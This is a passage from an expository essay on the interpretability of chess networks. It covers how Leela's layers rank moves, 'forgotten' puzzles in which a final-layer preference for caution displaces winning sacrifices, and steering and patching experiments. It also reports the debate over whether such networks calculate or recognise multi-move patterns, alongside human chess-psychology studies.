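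Each layer could then play in a tournament as a separate player. Every pair of layers played two games from each of 200 openings, with each layer always choosing its top move. The layers also played other programs on Lichess.

| Network read after | Tournament Elo | Lichess rapid rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
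| Layer 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Layer 14, the last | 2268 | 2237 |

Strength grows quickly up to layer 5, hardly at all between layers 5 and 10, and then very quickly. The last four layers add nearly 1,200 points, about 600 of them in the last layer alone. The later layers change the ranking of the moves rather than just increasing confidence in an early choice. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the middle layers' ranking had almost no correlation with the final ranking, although their probabilities were about as concentrated as the final ones.

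A layer with a low rating may still contain a lot of useful information. The policy head learned to read only the final lists, so an earlier layer may hold information in a form or a place that the head can't use. In the knight sacrifice on g6, the list for h4 matters most around layer 10, but the policy head doesn't use it to score the knight move. To get around this, other researchers have trained a separate reader for each layer to reproduce the final answer. That training would tend to hide the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues were looking for.

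In that puzzle, the favourite move after layers 4 to 8 is a rook move that attacks Black's queen. The sacrifice becomes the favourite after layer 9, with only 15%, then rises to 35% after layer 11 and 53% after layer 12. Much of this rise therefore comes before L12H12, the head that links h4 to g6, could contribute.

### From captures to checks to a sacrifice

Another puzzle uses the same idea with the colours reversed. Black's knight gives check on g3, White's h-pawn has to take it, and Black's rook mates on h6. The table shows the network's top move after selected layers, and the last column gives the probability of the knight sacrifice.

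| Read after | Favourite move | Its probability | Knight to g3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Quiet queen move to f2 | 24% | 7% |
| Layer 0 | Queen takes on e5 | 23% | 0.1% |
| Layer 3 | Queen takes on d2 | 26% | 8% |
| Layer 5 | Rook takes on e5 | 24% | 15% |
| Layer 6 | Knight to g3, check | 27% | 27% |
| Layer 9 | Queen to g1, check | 49% | 19% |
| Layer 11 | Knight to g3, check | 39% | 39% |
| Layer 12 | Rook to h6 | 52% | 28% |
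| Layer 13 | Knight to g3, check | 49% | 49% |
| Layer 14 | Knight to g3, check | 88% | 88% |

The network's top moves in the early layers are captures, which is roughly how a beginner plays. After layers 9 and 10, its top move is a queen check that loses the queen. Sandmann and colleagues think this choice reflects a learned rule that queen checks are often important.

The rook move after layer 12 is harder to explain. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that it might pin White's h-pawn and threaten the king, so it could be a real candidate. But the same move also gives mate on the third ply of the solution, and it is already legal in the starting position. If the network stores future moves in much the same form as present ones, the policy head might output the later mating move as the move to play now. One puzzle isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

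Not every puzzle follows this pattern. In one, the network favours the correct queen capture after most layers, including the first. In another, a simple rook capture reaches 87% after layer 3, and the winning bishop sacrifice becomes the top choice only after layer 12.

### Forgotten puzzles

In one puzzle, Black can force mate in three plies, starting with a queen capture on f1. The network gives this move a probability of 88.3% after layer 12 and 30.6% after layer 13, but only 5.8% in the final output. Its top move is then a queen retreat to c8, which leaves Black almost five pawns behind by Stockfish's evaluation.

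Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct first move ranks first after some earlier layer but not after the last. They searched the Lichess collection for these puzzles, using nearly the same selection rules as for the solved puzzles in the look-ahead experiments. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. Forgotten puzzles also occur with other Leela networks of different sizes.

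The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. This figure is high partly because the selection favours sacrifices. In a fairer comparison, using 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice in 57% of forgotten puzzles and 26% of solved ones. In the large collection, the correct first move is usually a check or a capture, but the network finally chooses a quiet move in 68.3% of cases.

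The network can rank the correct move first for several layers without having worked it out. The lens checks the network's choice after each layer, which gives it many chances to match the correct move, and early layers favour captures, which make up 77.9% of the correct moves. In the f1 puzzle, the queen capture already has 46% after layer 0, far too early for the kind of look-ahead researchers have found in this network.

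To find out whether look-ahead contributes, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, ablation and probing experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The results resemble those for solved puzzles:

- Patching the third ply's target square has an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. By their criterion, look-ahead is present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test this way.
- Cutting L12H12's link from the third ply's target square to the first's lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In the f1 puzzle, it lowers the move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.
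- Probes predict the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

A further test examines more directly how the network found the solution. In 2,068 of the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 link displaced the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, and also cutting the matching link in L13H3 raised this to 44.4%. Cutting each head's strongest other link instead displaced it in only 7.5%. Look-ahead was therefore necessary in a large minority of these cases. In the rest, look-ahead may have reached the first move by another route, or simpler rules may have been enough.

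### What the value head adds

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. In the f1 puzzle, it gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the queen capture and 0.3% after the retreat.

The comparison requires two more forward passes, one on each new position, so it does not show that the network had already found the correct move when it chose another. On the original position, the value head gives the player an average winning chance of 21.6%, with a draw at 42.1% and a loss at 36.3%. After the correct move, the winning chance rises to 75.6%. The value head thus detects most of these wins one ply later, but its estimate on the original position is about as low as the policy head's bad move would justify.

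Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network can solve a problem internally and still give the wrong answer. This conclusion is fair if "solving" means favouring the right move partly because of what follows it. There is no evidence that the network had also established that the move wins.

### A late preference for safety

Since look-ahead seems to work normally in these puzzles, something else must stop the correct move from ranking first. In 63.4% of them, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention heads have run, so the change must happen in that layer's feed-forward part, the last step before the policy head.

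Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe moves. To measure it, they used formulas for king safety and threats from Stockfish 8, an old version whose evaluation people wrote by hand. For each concept *c*, a layer's preference is

Σ (probability of move *m*) × (*c* after *m* − *c* before *m*).

Suppose a layer gives 60% probability to a move that makes the player's king 10 points safer and 40% to one that makes it 5 points less safe. Its preference for king safety is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. In ordinary positions, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

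This shift could accompany the forgetting without causing it, so the next experiment reduced the preference directly. For each concept, Sandmann and colleagues found the direction *v* in the network's numbers that most increases the final preference for it. They then changed the list for every square after a chosen layer:

new list = old list + *α* × (average length of a list) × *v*.

The best setting used *α* = −0.5 after layer 13, which made the network less responsive to the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues chose this setting using the 10,000 ordinary puzzles, then tried it on the forgotten puzzles and recovered 71.7% of them. Random directions had a much smaller effect.

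Steering raised the share of ordinary puzzles solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%, with 519 gains and 129 losses. The gains include 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. These figures imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 original failures were forgotten puzzles. Steering therefore does more than recover lost solutions. It also makes the network more aggressive, which helps because the answer to a puzzle is so often a sacrifice.

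The direction seems to do more than promote captures and checks regardless of their risk. Sandmann and colleagues found that concepts that better separate these moves from others also tend to work better for steering, but three of the four safety-related concepts work even better than expected from this trend. They also tried steering after layer 2. In the puzzles that this steering recovered, the middle layers' choices changed little, and about three quarters of the correct move's gain appeared in the final layer. This is good evidence that caution harms the network's choice in the final layer, though nobody has yet worked out how.

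This caution is presumably useful in other positions. The same final layer makes the network about 600 points stronger, and in an ordinary game most moves that give up a queen are mistakes.

### What training and search would choose

The network learned to imitate a search, so it might avoid these sacrifices because the search avoids them too. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the original training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. The network would therefore have learned to play the solutions if these positions had occurred in training. Most likely they never did, and the network applied a preference that suits common positions to rare ones.

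The full engine corrects most of these errors when it searches. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the engine plays the right first move. In the last column, the search takes its move probabilities from layer 13 instead of the final layer.

| Limit on positions searched | Normal policy | Policy read after layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
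| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first figure is zero by definition. The last layer's low probability for the move only delays its discovery. With more positions, the search eventually tries the move, then visits it more often because the value head scores the result highly. On solved puzzles the last layer helps, but its advantage almost disappears once the search has examined 32 positions.

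### Changing layers and changing one's mind

The network's choices in the g3 puzzle superficially resemble one of de Groot's protocols. If each layer's top move counted as the move under examination, the network would return to the knight sacrifice twice after switching to another move, much as Prins kept coming back to Bxd5.

Between layers 8 and 9, the probability of the sacrifice barely changes, from 20% to 19%, while that of the queen check rises from 15% to 49%. The network updates the information behind every move's score in each layer, and a move can lose first place just because another has gained. The sacrifice lost first place this way, without the network ever setting it aside and later returning to it.

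Progressive deepening also requires each return to a move to add something new. The lens shows that a move has become more likely, but not that the network has looked any further ahead along it. The layers also don't start again from the original position.

Human players usually abandon a sacrifice because they have found a reply by the opponent that refutes it. In forgotten puzzles the sacrifice works, so no such reply exists. The network's switch to another move in the last layer therefore looks more like a general bias against risky moves than the result of checking this particular sacrifice.

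Masters' first choices after 15 seconds were as good as their final ones, but the moves the network favours in its early layers are at beginner level. A whole forward pass may therefore be more like the moment before a master's first idea comes to mind, which thinking aloud can't record, than the minutes of deliberation that follow.

### When a familiar idea blocks a better one

Players can also miss a move that they are able to find. Psychologists call one form of this the *Einstellung* (mental set) effect, in which a familiar method stops people from noticing a better one. In the classic demonstration, from 1942, Abraham Luchins had people solve five measuring problems with water jugs, all by the same method. More than 80% then missed a shorter method on the next two problems. On a problem that only the shorter method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the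 first five problems.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the same effect in chess. They asked players to find the shortest solution in positions that also had a longer, more familiar one. In the best-known position, which Scientific American describes, the familiar solution is a smothered mate, in which a knight mates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The smothered mate takes five moves by the player (nine plies), while the shorter mate takes three (five plies).

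The familiar solution prevented even experts from finding the better one. It reduced their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker, or about 600 rating points if a standard deviation is 200. It affected stronger players less.

The players could find the better move when no familiar solution distracted them. Bilalić and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Saariluoma with two groups of six players. When the position contained a familiar solution, only 11% of the solutions chosen were the best one. When Saariluoma moved one piece so that the familiar solution no longer worked, 69% of players found the best solution. Steering the network similarly reveals an ability that its original choice did not show.

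Eye movements suggest how a player's first idea blocks others. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) found that the first idea draws players' attention to information that fits it and away from information that doesn't, even when they believe they are looking for alternatives.

Forgotten puzzles differ from the human case in two ways. Players think of the familiar idea first, and it keeps them from looking where the better one is, whereas the network finds the better move first, at least according to the lens, and something else displaces it later. The network also falls back on a general preference for caution rather than on a particular pattern it has seen before. A smothered mate often involves giving up the queen, so the familiar idea that traps a player can be the kind of move that the network drops in its last layer.

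The errors also differ in their consequences. The smothered mate still wins, only more slowly, so a player who has found it has little reason to keep looking. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, also tested positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it (each group had 17 players, according to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*), and their attention gradually moved away from it. The network often gives up a forced win for a move that loses. Experts can look again when they notice that a familiar move fails, but a network that plays after one forward pass cannot. Adding search lets it reconsider, and it then solves nearly all the forgotten puzzles.

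### Stronger play and later layers

The network's play improves greatly in its last layers, and one possible explanation is simply that later layers look further ahead. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) provides a way to examine this idea in another network, Maia-3, which imitates human players and takes a rating as part of its input. Raising this rating from 700 to 2500 changes the network's moves but not its parameters.

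The version Litman used has 8 layers with 16 attention heads each. Litman switched off each head in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much the score of a given move changed. The average layer at which the heads matter is then

Σ (layer number × size of the effect) / Σ (size of the effect).

If the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 have a total effect of 1, the average layer, weighted by effect, is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3.

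For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, the average moved 0.88 layers deeper between the lowest rating and the highest. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved about half a layer. The average rose at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces. Quiet moves and blunders also shifted, even though blunders became less likely as the rating rose, so growing confidence in a good move cannot fully explain the shift.

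When the network is asked for stronger play, its later layers add specialised work to the basic work of the early layers. One head in layer 2 has about the same effect on forks at every rating. Two later heads, in layers 5 and 7, become four to eight times as influential on knight forks as the rating rises, and at 2500 they account for 30% of the total effect. One of them seems to connect a valuable piece with squares from which a knight could fork it.

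Litman notes that the direction agrees with van Opheusden and colleagues' finding that people plan further ahead as they gain experience. But if later layers handled later plies, solutions that take more plies should shift more as the rating rises. Litman measured how much further each puzzle's solution shifted than the best other move in the same position:

| Type of solution | Extra shift in layers | 95% interval |
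|---|---|---|
| Mate in one (1 ply) | 0.154 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
| Mate in two (3 plies) | 0.098 | 0.053 to 0.143 |
| Mate in three (5 plies) | 0.115 | 0.062 to 0.164 |
| Sacrifice | 0.012 | −0.037 to 0.063 |
| Knight fork of king and queen | 0.513 | 0.480 to 0.546 |

The three kinds of mate do not fall in order of length, and their intervals overlap. Sacrifices, which often bring a gain only after several plies, show no extra shift. The kind of tactic matters much more than the length of the line.

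These figures measure how far the work shifts as the rating rises, not which layers it uses at any one rating. Long mates could still rely on later layers than short ones at every rating without this comparison showing it. The study also left out the feed-forward parts, where Leela's network seems to lose most of its solutions. But Leela's network is also a reason not to equate layers with plies, since L12H12 links the first ply to later ones at several distances within one layer.

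## Whether the network calculates or recognises multi-move patterns

Changing the network's numbers for h4 makes it less likely to play the knight sacrifice on g6, and a probe can predict the rook's later move to h4. A chess player who writes on the forum LessWrong as p.b. accepts both results but doubts that they show look-ahead. In a comment on a blog post about the work of Jenner and colleagues, p.b. suggested that the network has learned *multi-move patterns*, which are patterns in the current position that include conditions on where pieces can go later.

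### Learning the exceptions

On p.b.'s account, the network first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. The move sometimes fails, so the network learns exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network that has learned enough of these exceptions must track whether the rook will be able to use h4. Patching h4 would then disrupt the pattern, just as it would disrupt a calculation.

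The two accounts make different predictions about an exception that never came up in training. Suppose no training position contained a piece that could block this kind of mate. The network may still register that the bishop on d2 can reach h6, because bishops move along diagonals in every game. But it has never learned to connect that fact with the sacrifice, so if it only matches patterns, it would play the knight move anyway. A network that followed the line would get as far as the rook's check, find the bishop's reply and reject the sacrifice.

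Lin and colleagues found a feature in BT4 that could be part of a multi-move pattern. It responds to squares where an enemy rook or queen could give check within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way. This description fits 98.3% of the activations they sampled. A single feature can therefore contain information about a later check, and the network may not need to work through a line of moves to get it.

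Jenner replied that patterns can be narrow or broad. From one example of a bishop blocking a mate on h4, a network might learn only that case. Or it might learn to recognise the same block on h3, on any file, against any rook mate, or even when the rook is trapping a queen. Jenner thinks Leela is somewhere in the middle, because the same attention heads seem to handle future moves in many kinds of position. But p.b. still counts even the broadest of these as pattern recognition. Calculation can make a player almost certain about a combination nobody has seen before, and nearly every long combination is new because the possibilities multiply with each ply.

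Diogo Cruz found that the attention head L12H12 links squares in much the same way at several distances along a line. This gives Jenner some support, because the similarity would be surprising if the network stored each tactic separately. But in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

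### A test with composed problems

In 2024, p.b. tested the objection on composed problems, which people invent as puzzles and which often look unlike positions from real games. p.b. took 193,704 of them from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, and kept 54,424 after removing those with made-up rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish. In many of these, White is so far ahead that several moves win and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela was never trained to do. Only 1,895 had exactly one winning move, and 1,274 of those were mates in fewer than ten full moves.

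The network's top move was the winning one in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. To find out whether it had seen why the move wins, p.b. also looked at the value head's estimate of White's winning chances. A calculating player should find short mates more easily than long ones, and should be almost certain of winning after finding one. Neither was true of the network:

- It found the first move of long mates more often than that of short ones.
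- Its estimate of the winning chances averaged about 40% on the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% on those it missed.
- On solved problems in which White was far behind in material, the average estimate dropped to zero.

Longer mates are harder to calculate because each ply is another chance to make a mistake. A player who gets each ply right 95% of the time would follow a mate in two (three plies) correctly about 86% of the time, but a mate in eight (15 plies) only 46% of the time. Material matters less to a calculating player, because a forced mate wins however many pieces White has lost.

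### What the results can and cannot rule out

The result about length is weak evidence against look-ahead. According to p.b., short mates probably have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves for the clever ideas. If so, the harder first moves could hide any advantage look-ahead gives on short mates. Many of the problems are also longer than seven plies, which is about as far as researchers have detected look-ahead in this network, so length beyond that might make no difference.

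On ordinary Lichess puzzles, BT4 solves a smaller share of long mates than of short ones. This is consistent with calculation, but also with pattern recognition, because any particular long combination appears less often in training than a short one. Comparing long and short mates helps distinguish the two explanations only if the positions are equally familiar and their first moves equally natural.

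The low winning estimates are harder to reconcile with calculation. The average of 40% in solved problems could mean that the network detected the mate in about one in seven of them, if it gave White a 100% chance in those and 30% in the rest, as it did in the problems it missed (1/7 × 100% + 6/7 × 30% = 40%). But p.b. also compared the whole distributions and found little difference between solved and unsolved problems, with no sign of a separate group with much higher estimates.

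The network therefore usually picked the winning move in these problems without establishing that the move wins. It could still have used some information about later moves. In forgotten puzzles, where the network's final choice is wrong, the usual signs of look-ahead appear even though the value head's estimate is low. Looking ahead, in the broad sense Jenner and colleagues use, does not require the network to determine how the line ends.

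The value head can also respond to a mate. It did so in an unpublished experiment with two mating lines that Jenner described to Filan, but the team tried this on only a few positions.

### Luck, difficulty and how much Leela looks ahead

In a reply to p.b., Jenner suggested that the composed problems are too hard for Leela and that it often gets the first move right partly by luck, because a move can look natural for reasons unrelated to the solution. Jenner and colleagues had tried to avoid such cases by discarding puzzles that a much weaker network could also solve.

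This explanation leads to predictions that are fairly easy to test. On the composed problems, Jenner expected the patching effects to be smaller, the weak network to give the right first move a noticeable probability, and Leela to be less confident than on the puzzles in the original study. Leela should also get some later moves wrong even after finding the first. If it played nearly all the later moves correctly when given each new position, luck would be a less likely explanation, although Leela could still be solving the problem one move at a time.

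Filtering the problems with a weaker network would be an obvious improvement, and p.b. had considered it. But the filter would select problems that this kind of network is bad at solving, so critics could say the test was rigged to make the larger network fail too. The original study's filters have the opposite effect, since they select puzzles that the large network solves confidently. Reporting results both with and without filtering would show how much it affects them.

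Jenner and p.b. both allow for a mixture of pattern recognition and look-ahead. Jenner thinks it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expects most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The mixture p.b. considers possible is mostly pattern recognition, with look-ahead contributing occasionally. Jenner thinks the test positions were too unusual to support the stronger conclusion that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's puzzle-solving.

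p.b. and Jenner also disagree about what a network that learns to search should look like. p.b. expects such a network to discard many of its patterns at some point and replace them with a general method, as networks trained on small artificial tasks sometimes do, because a search needs less stored knowledge. Jenner doesn't expect a clear turning point. Jenner sees a table of memorised positions and a search through every line without any rules of thumb as opposite ends of a range, with Leela far from both.

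### Controls that change the explanation

Experiments on two other chess networks show that an intervention can easily suggest the wrong explanation. The 2026 paper *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* describes the first, a search for *absolute pins* inside the 270-million-parameter network that Ruoss and colleagues trained. In an absolute pin, a piece can't legally move because it is shielding its king from an enemy bishop, rook or queen. A probe detected pins much better in this network than in the bare board encoding or in an untrained network.

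The researchers then changed the network's numbers along the direction associated with pins, and its estimates of the winning chances changed. As a placebo, they also tried the direction for a broader concept, in which a king stands in line with a bishop, rook or queen. A change of the same size along that direction had a larger effect, although the two directions were almost at right angles. This weakens the evidence that the network uses information about pins. The network's recommended move also rarely changed, even though its estimates often moved from one range to another.

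Jenner and colleagues' results are stronger on the second point because the team measured the probability of the move itself. Jenner told Filan that small interventions often lowered the top move's probability from 50% or 60% to around 10%. Their study also has some demanding controls, including the comparison between rook, bishop and knight heads. A placebo like the one for pins would be a square that resembles the third ply's target except that the piece won't go there. In the g6 puzzle, it might be another square on the h-file. If patching that square had the same effect, the network might only be using the fact that the file is open.

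The other example comes from a small version of Maia-3, the network that imitates human players. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* describes an attention head that at first seemed to detect forks. Switching it off lowered the score of knight moves that fork the king and queen by 2.78 on average, while switching off any other head in that layer changed the score by no more than 0.14. But when a pawn made the same kind of fork, switching the head off raised the score by 0.10.

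Further tests on other knight moves showed that the head raises the scores of those that create real threats and lowers the scores of pointless ones. Switching it off raised the scores of bad, quiet knight moves by 0.78. The original measurement was correct, but it came only from knight forks, so it couldn't show whether the head detects forks specifically or evaluates knight moves in general.

L12H12 could have a broader function of this kind. Cruz found that it links the third ply's target square to the first's even in some puzzles where Leela doesn't choose the correct move. This is consistent with either a head that carries information about a promising follow-up before the network selects a move or one that responds to strong threats on nearby squares. Jenner told Filan that the team couldn't think of any explanation for its strongest effects other than look-ahead, but admitted that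 it is hard to rule one out.

### Applying the same tests to players

A strong player would not need to calculate the knight sacrifice either. In a blitz game, p.b. would check that the conditions for the pattern hold and then play it at once. Calculation feels different to p.b. because it takes effort and involves changing the position in one's mind one move at a time. Gobet and Simon note that strong players replaying a game from memory recall longer sequences of moves as single chunks, so a master could have stored the sacrifice and the mate together.

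If researchers could remove h4 from that master's memory of the position, the master would probably stop playing the sacrifice, but this would not prove that the master had calculated it. The same result would therefore not prove that a network calculates. It would also be inconsistent to dismiss a network as merely recognising patterns for doing what experts often do. The tests in the table could apply to both humans and networks.

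| Test | Expected with calculation | Expected with stored multi-move patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combination, unfamiliar refutation | Rejects the combination | Plays it anyway |
| Confidence after finding a forced mate | Almost certain of winning | Still influenced by material and general features |
| Longer line, equally familiar position | More mistakes with each extra ply | Little change if the whole pattern is known |
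| Two good lines, with the end of one changed | Switches to the line with the better result | Switches only if the change affects a known pattern |

Masters don't always produce the results in the middle column. In Saariluoma's experiments, they often chose a long, familiar mate over a short, unusual one. The American master Raymond Weinstein chose the winning capture in de Groot's position A while admitting that he hadn't seen everything, so humans can also find the correct move without being certain of it. A fair test of confidence would be to ask players to estimate their winning chances as soon as they chose a move, then compare their estimates for solved and unsolved problems, as p.b. did for Leela.

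Holding and Reynolds's experiment with semi-random boards suggests that strong players can also work out unfamiliar positions. But even a random board contains a few familiar groups of pieces, according to Gobet and Simon, so randomising a position makes recognition less useful but does not eliminate it.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses this approach with language models. Its test positions have randomly placed pieces and fewer pawns than usual, because many familiar patterns involve pawn structure. The positions are therefore mostly tactical, so the test measures calculation more than long-term planning. Giving the same positions to people and to Leela would be a good way to compare how much worse each plays when the position is unfamiliar.

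### A network in unfamiliar positions

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network that plays without search. They removed the roughly 2.5 million training positions, out of 528 million, that can arise only after a pawn has turned into another piece. Examples include positions with three white queens, or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour.

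The trained network still solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. Its performance dropped more in positions that weren't puzzles, where its choice matched Stockfish's top move about 30% of the time, compared with 56% in familiar positions. The puzzles have one clearly best move, which may make them easier to get right. A third queen also hardly changes most tactics, so many of the solutions may have been ordinary patterns on an unusual board.

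The network made an illegal move in four of the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, each time by moving a pinned piece. In one, it moved Black's queen to g2 for what looked like checkmate, but the queen was shielding its own king from White's queen. This is the kind of mistake to expect from a network that has learned a pattern but not one of its exceptions. The mistake was rare, given that 342 of the positions contained a pinned piece.

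The network's results in whole games depended on the opponent. Mészáros and colleagues entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces at the start. Against people on Lichess, its ratings for the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people, like the network, play worse in Chess960 because they rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, while Stockfish searches as usual. Lichess also rates the two games in separate pools, so the network may not play both equally well despite its similar ratings.

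In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network finished last in this variant, although it won 107 of its 500 games. This must be partly because it had learned to pursue the wrong goal when playing Black. Horde changes both the goal and the pieces, so it is hard to tell whether a network has failed to look ahead or has looked ahead and misjudged the result.

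### Experiments that could decide

The most direct experiment would be to train one network on ordinary data and a second on the same data with one exception removed, by leaving out every position in which a bishop drops back to block a rook's mate. The second network would still see bishops blocking other checks and rooks giving mate. Researchers could then test both networks on pairs of positions that differ only in whether a bishop can make the saving move. If the second network rejected the sacrifice as reliably as the first, it must have combined things it had learned separately. If it kept playing the sacrifice, that would strongly support p.b.'s account.

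Leela's policy head learns from a search, so its target for a position can reflect a block that the search found several plies ahead. Researchers would therefore have to remove such positions from the training data, as well as those in which the block is possible on the next ply. They would also have to train a third network with the same number of randomly chosen positions missing. Finally, they would need to vary how broad a range of positions they remove, because success with a bishop on another diagonal would be much weaker evidence of calculation than success with a new kind of defence.

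In a related proposal, p.b. suggested training one part of the network to choose moves and another to predict forced mates. The training data for the second part would leave out one kind of mate, which the first part would still learn to play. A network that looks ahead could still predict this mate by following its own moves to the end. But Jenner pointed out that the two parts might share most of their layers, so the second could use what the first had learned without following any line. Failure to predict the omitted mate would therefore be more informative than success.

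Changing the rules offers another test. In a *helpmate*, both sides cooperate to get one king mated. In the three-ply table of White and Black moves, the usual value is

max (over White's first ply) of min (over Black's reply) of max (over White's answer) of *f* = +2.

If Black cooperates, the min becomes a max, and the value is +9. White then plays B, which was previously the losing move. A search program needs only this one change, whereas many tactical patterns become useless because they depend on the opponent defending.

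p.b. expects Leela to learn helpmates quickly with further training if it has a general method for looking ahead. Jenner also expects it to learn them faster than a new network, but mainly because it already knows a lot about how pieces move and what checkmate looks like. Learning faster than a new network would therefore not be enough to show that Leela has such a method. A better comparison would use a network with similar knowledge of the pieces but weaker signs of look-ahead, such as an earlier version from the same training run. Researchers could then check whether Leela learns faster than this network, and whether heads such as L12H12 carry information about the new mates back to the first ply.

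The experiment would be easier to run on people, because a strong player who has never seen a helpmate can start solving them as soon as someone explains the rule. If such players did well from the first problem while the network needed thousands of examples, the players would be able to use what they know more flexibly than the network can. The players and the network might still handle familiar sacrifices similarly.
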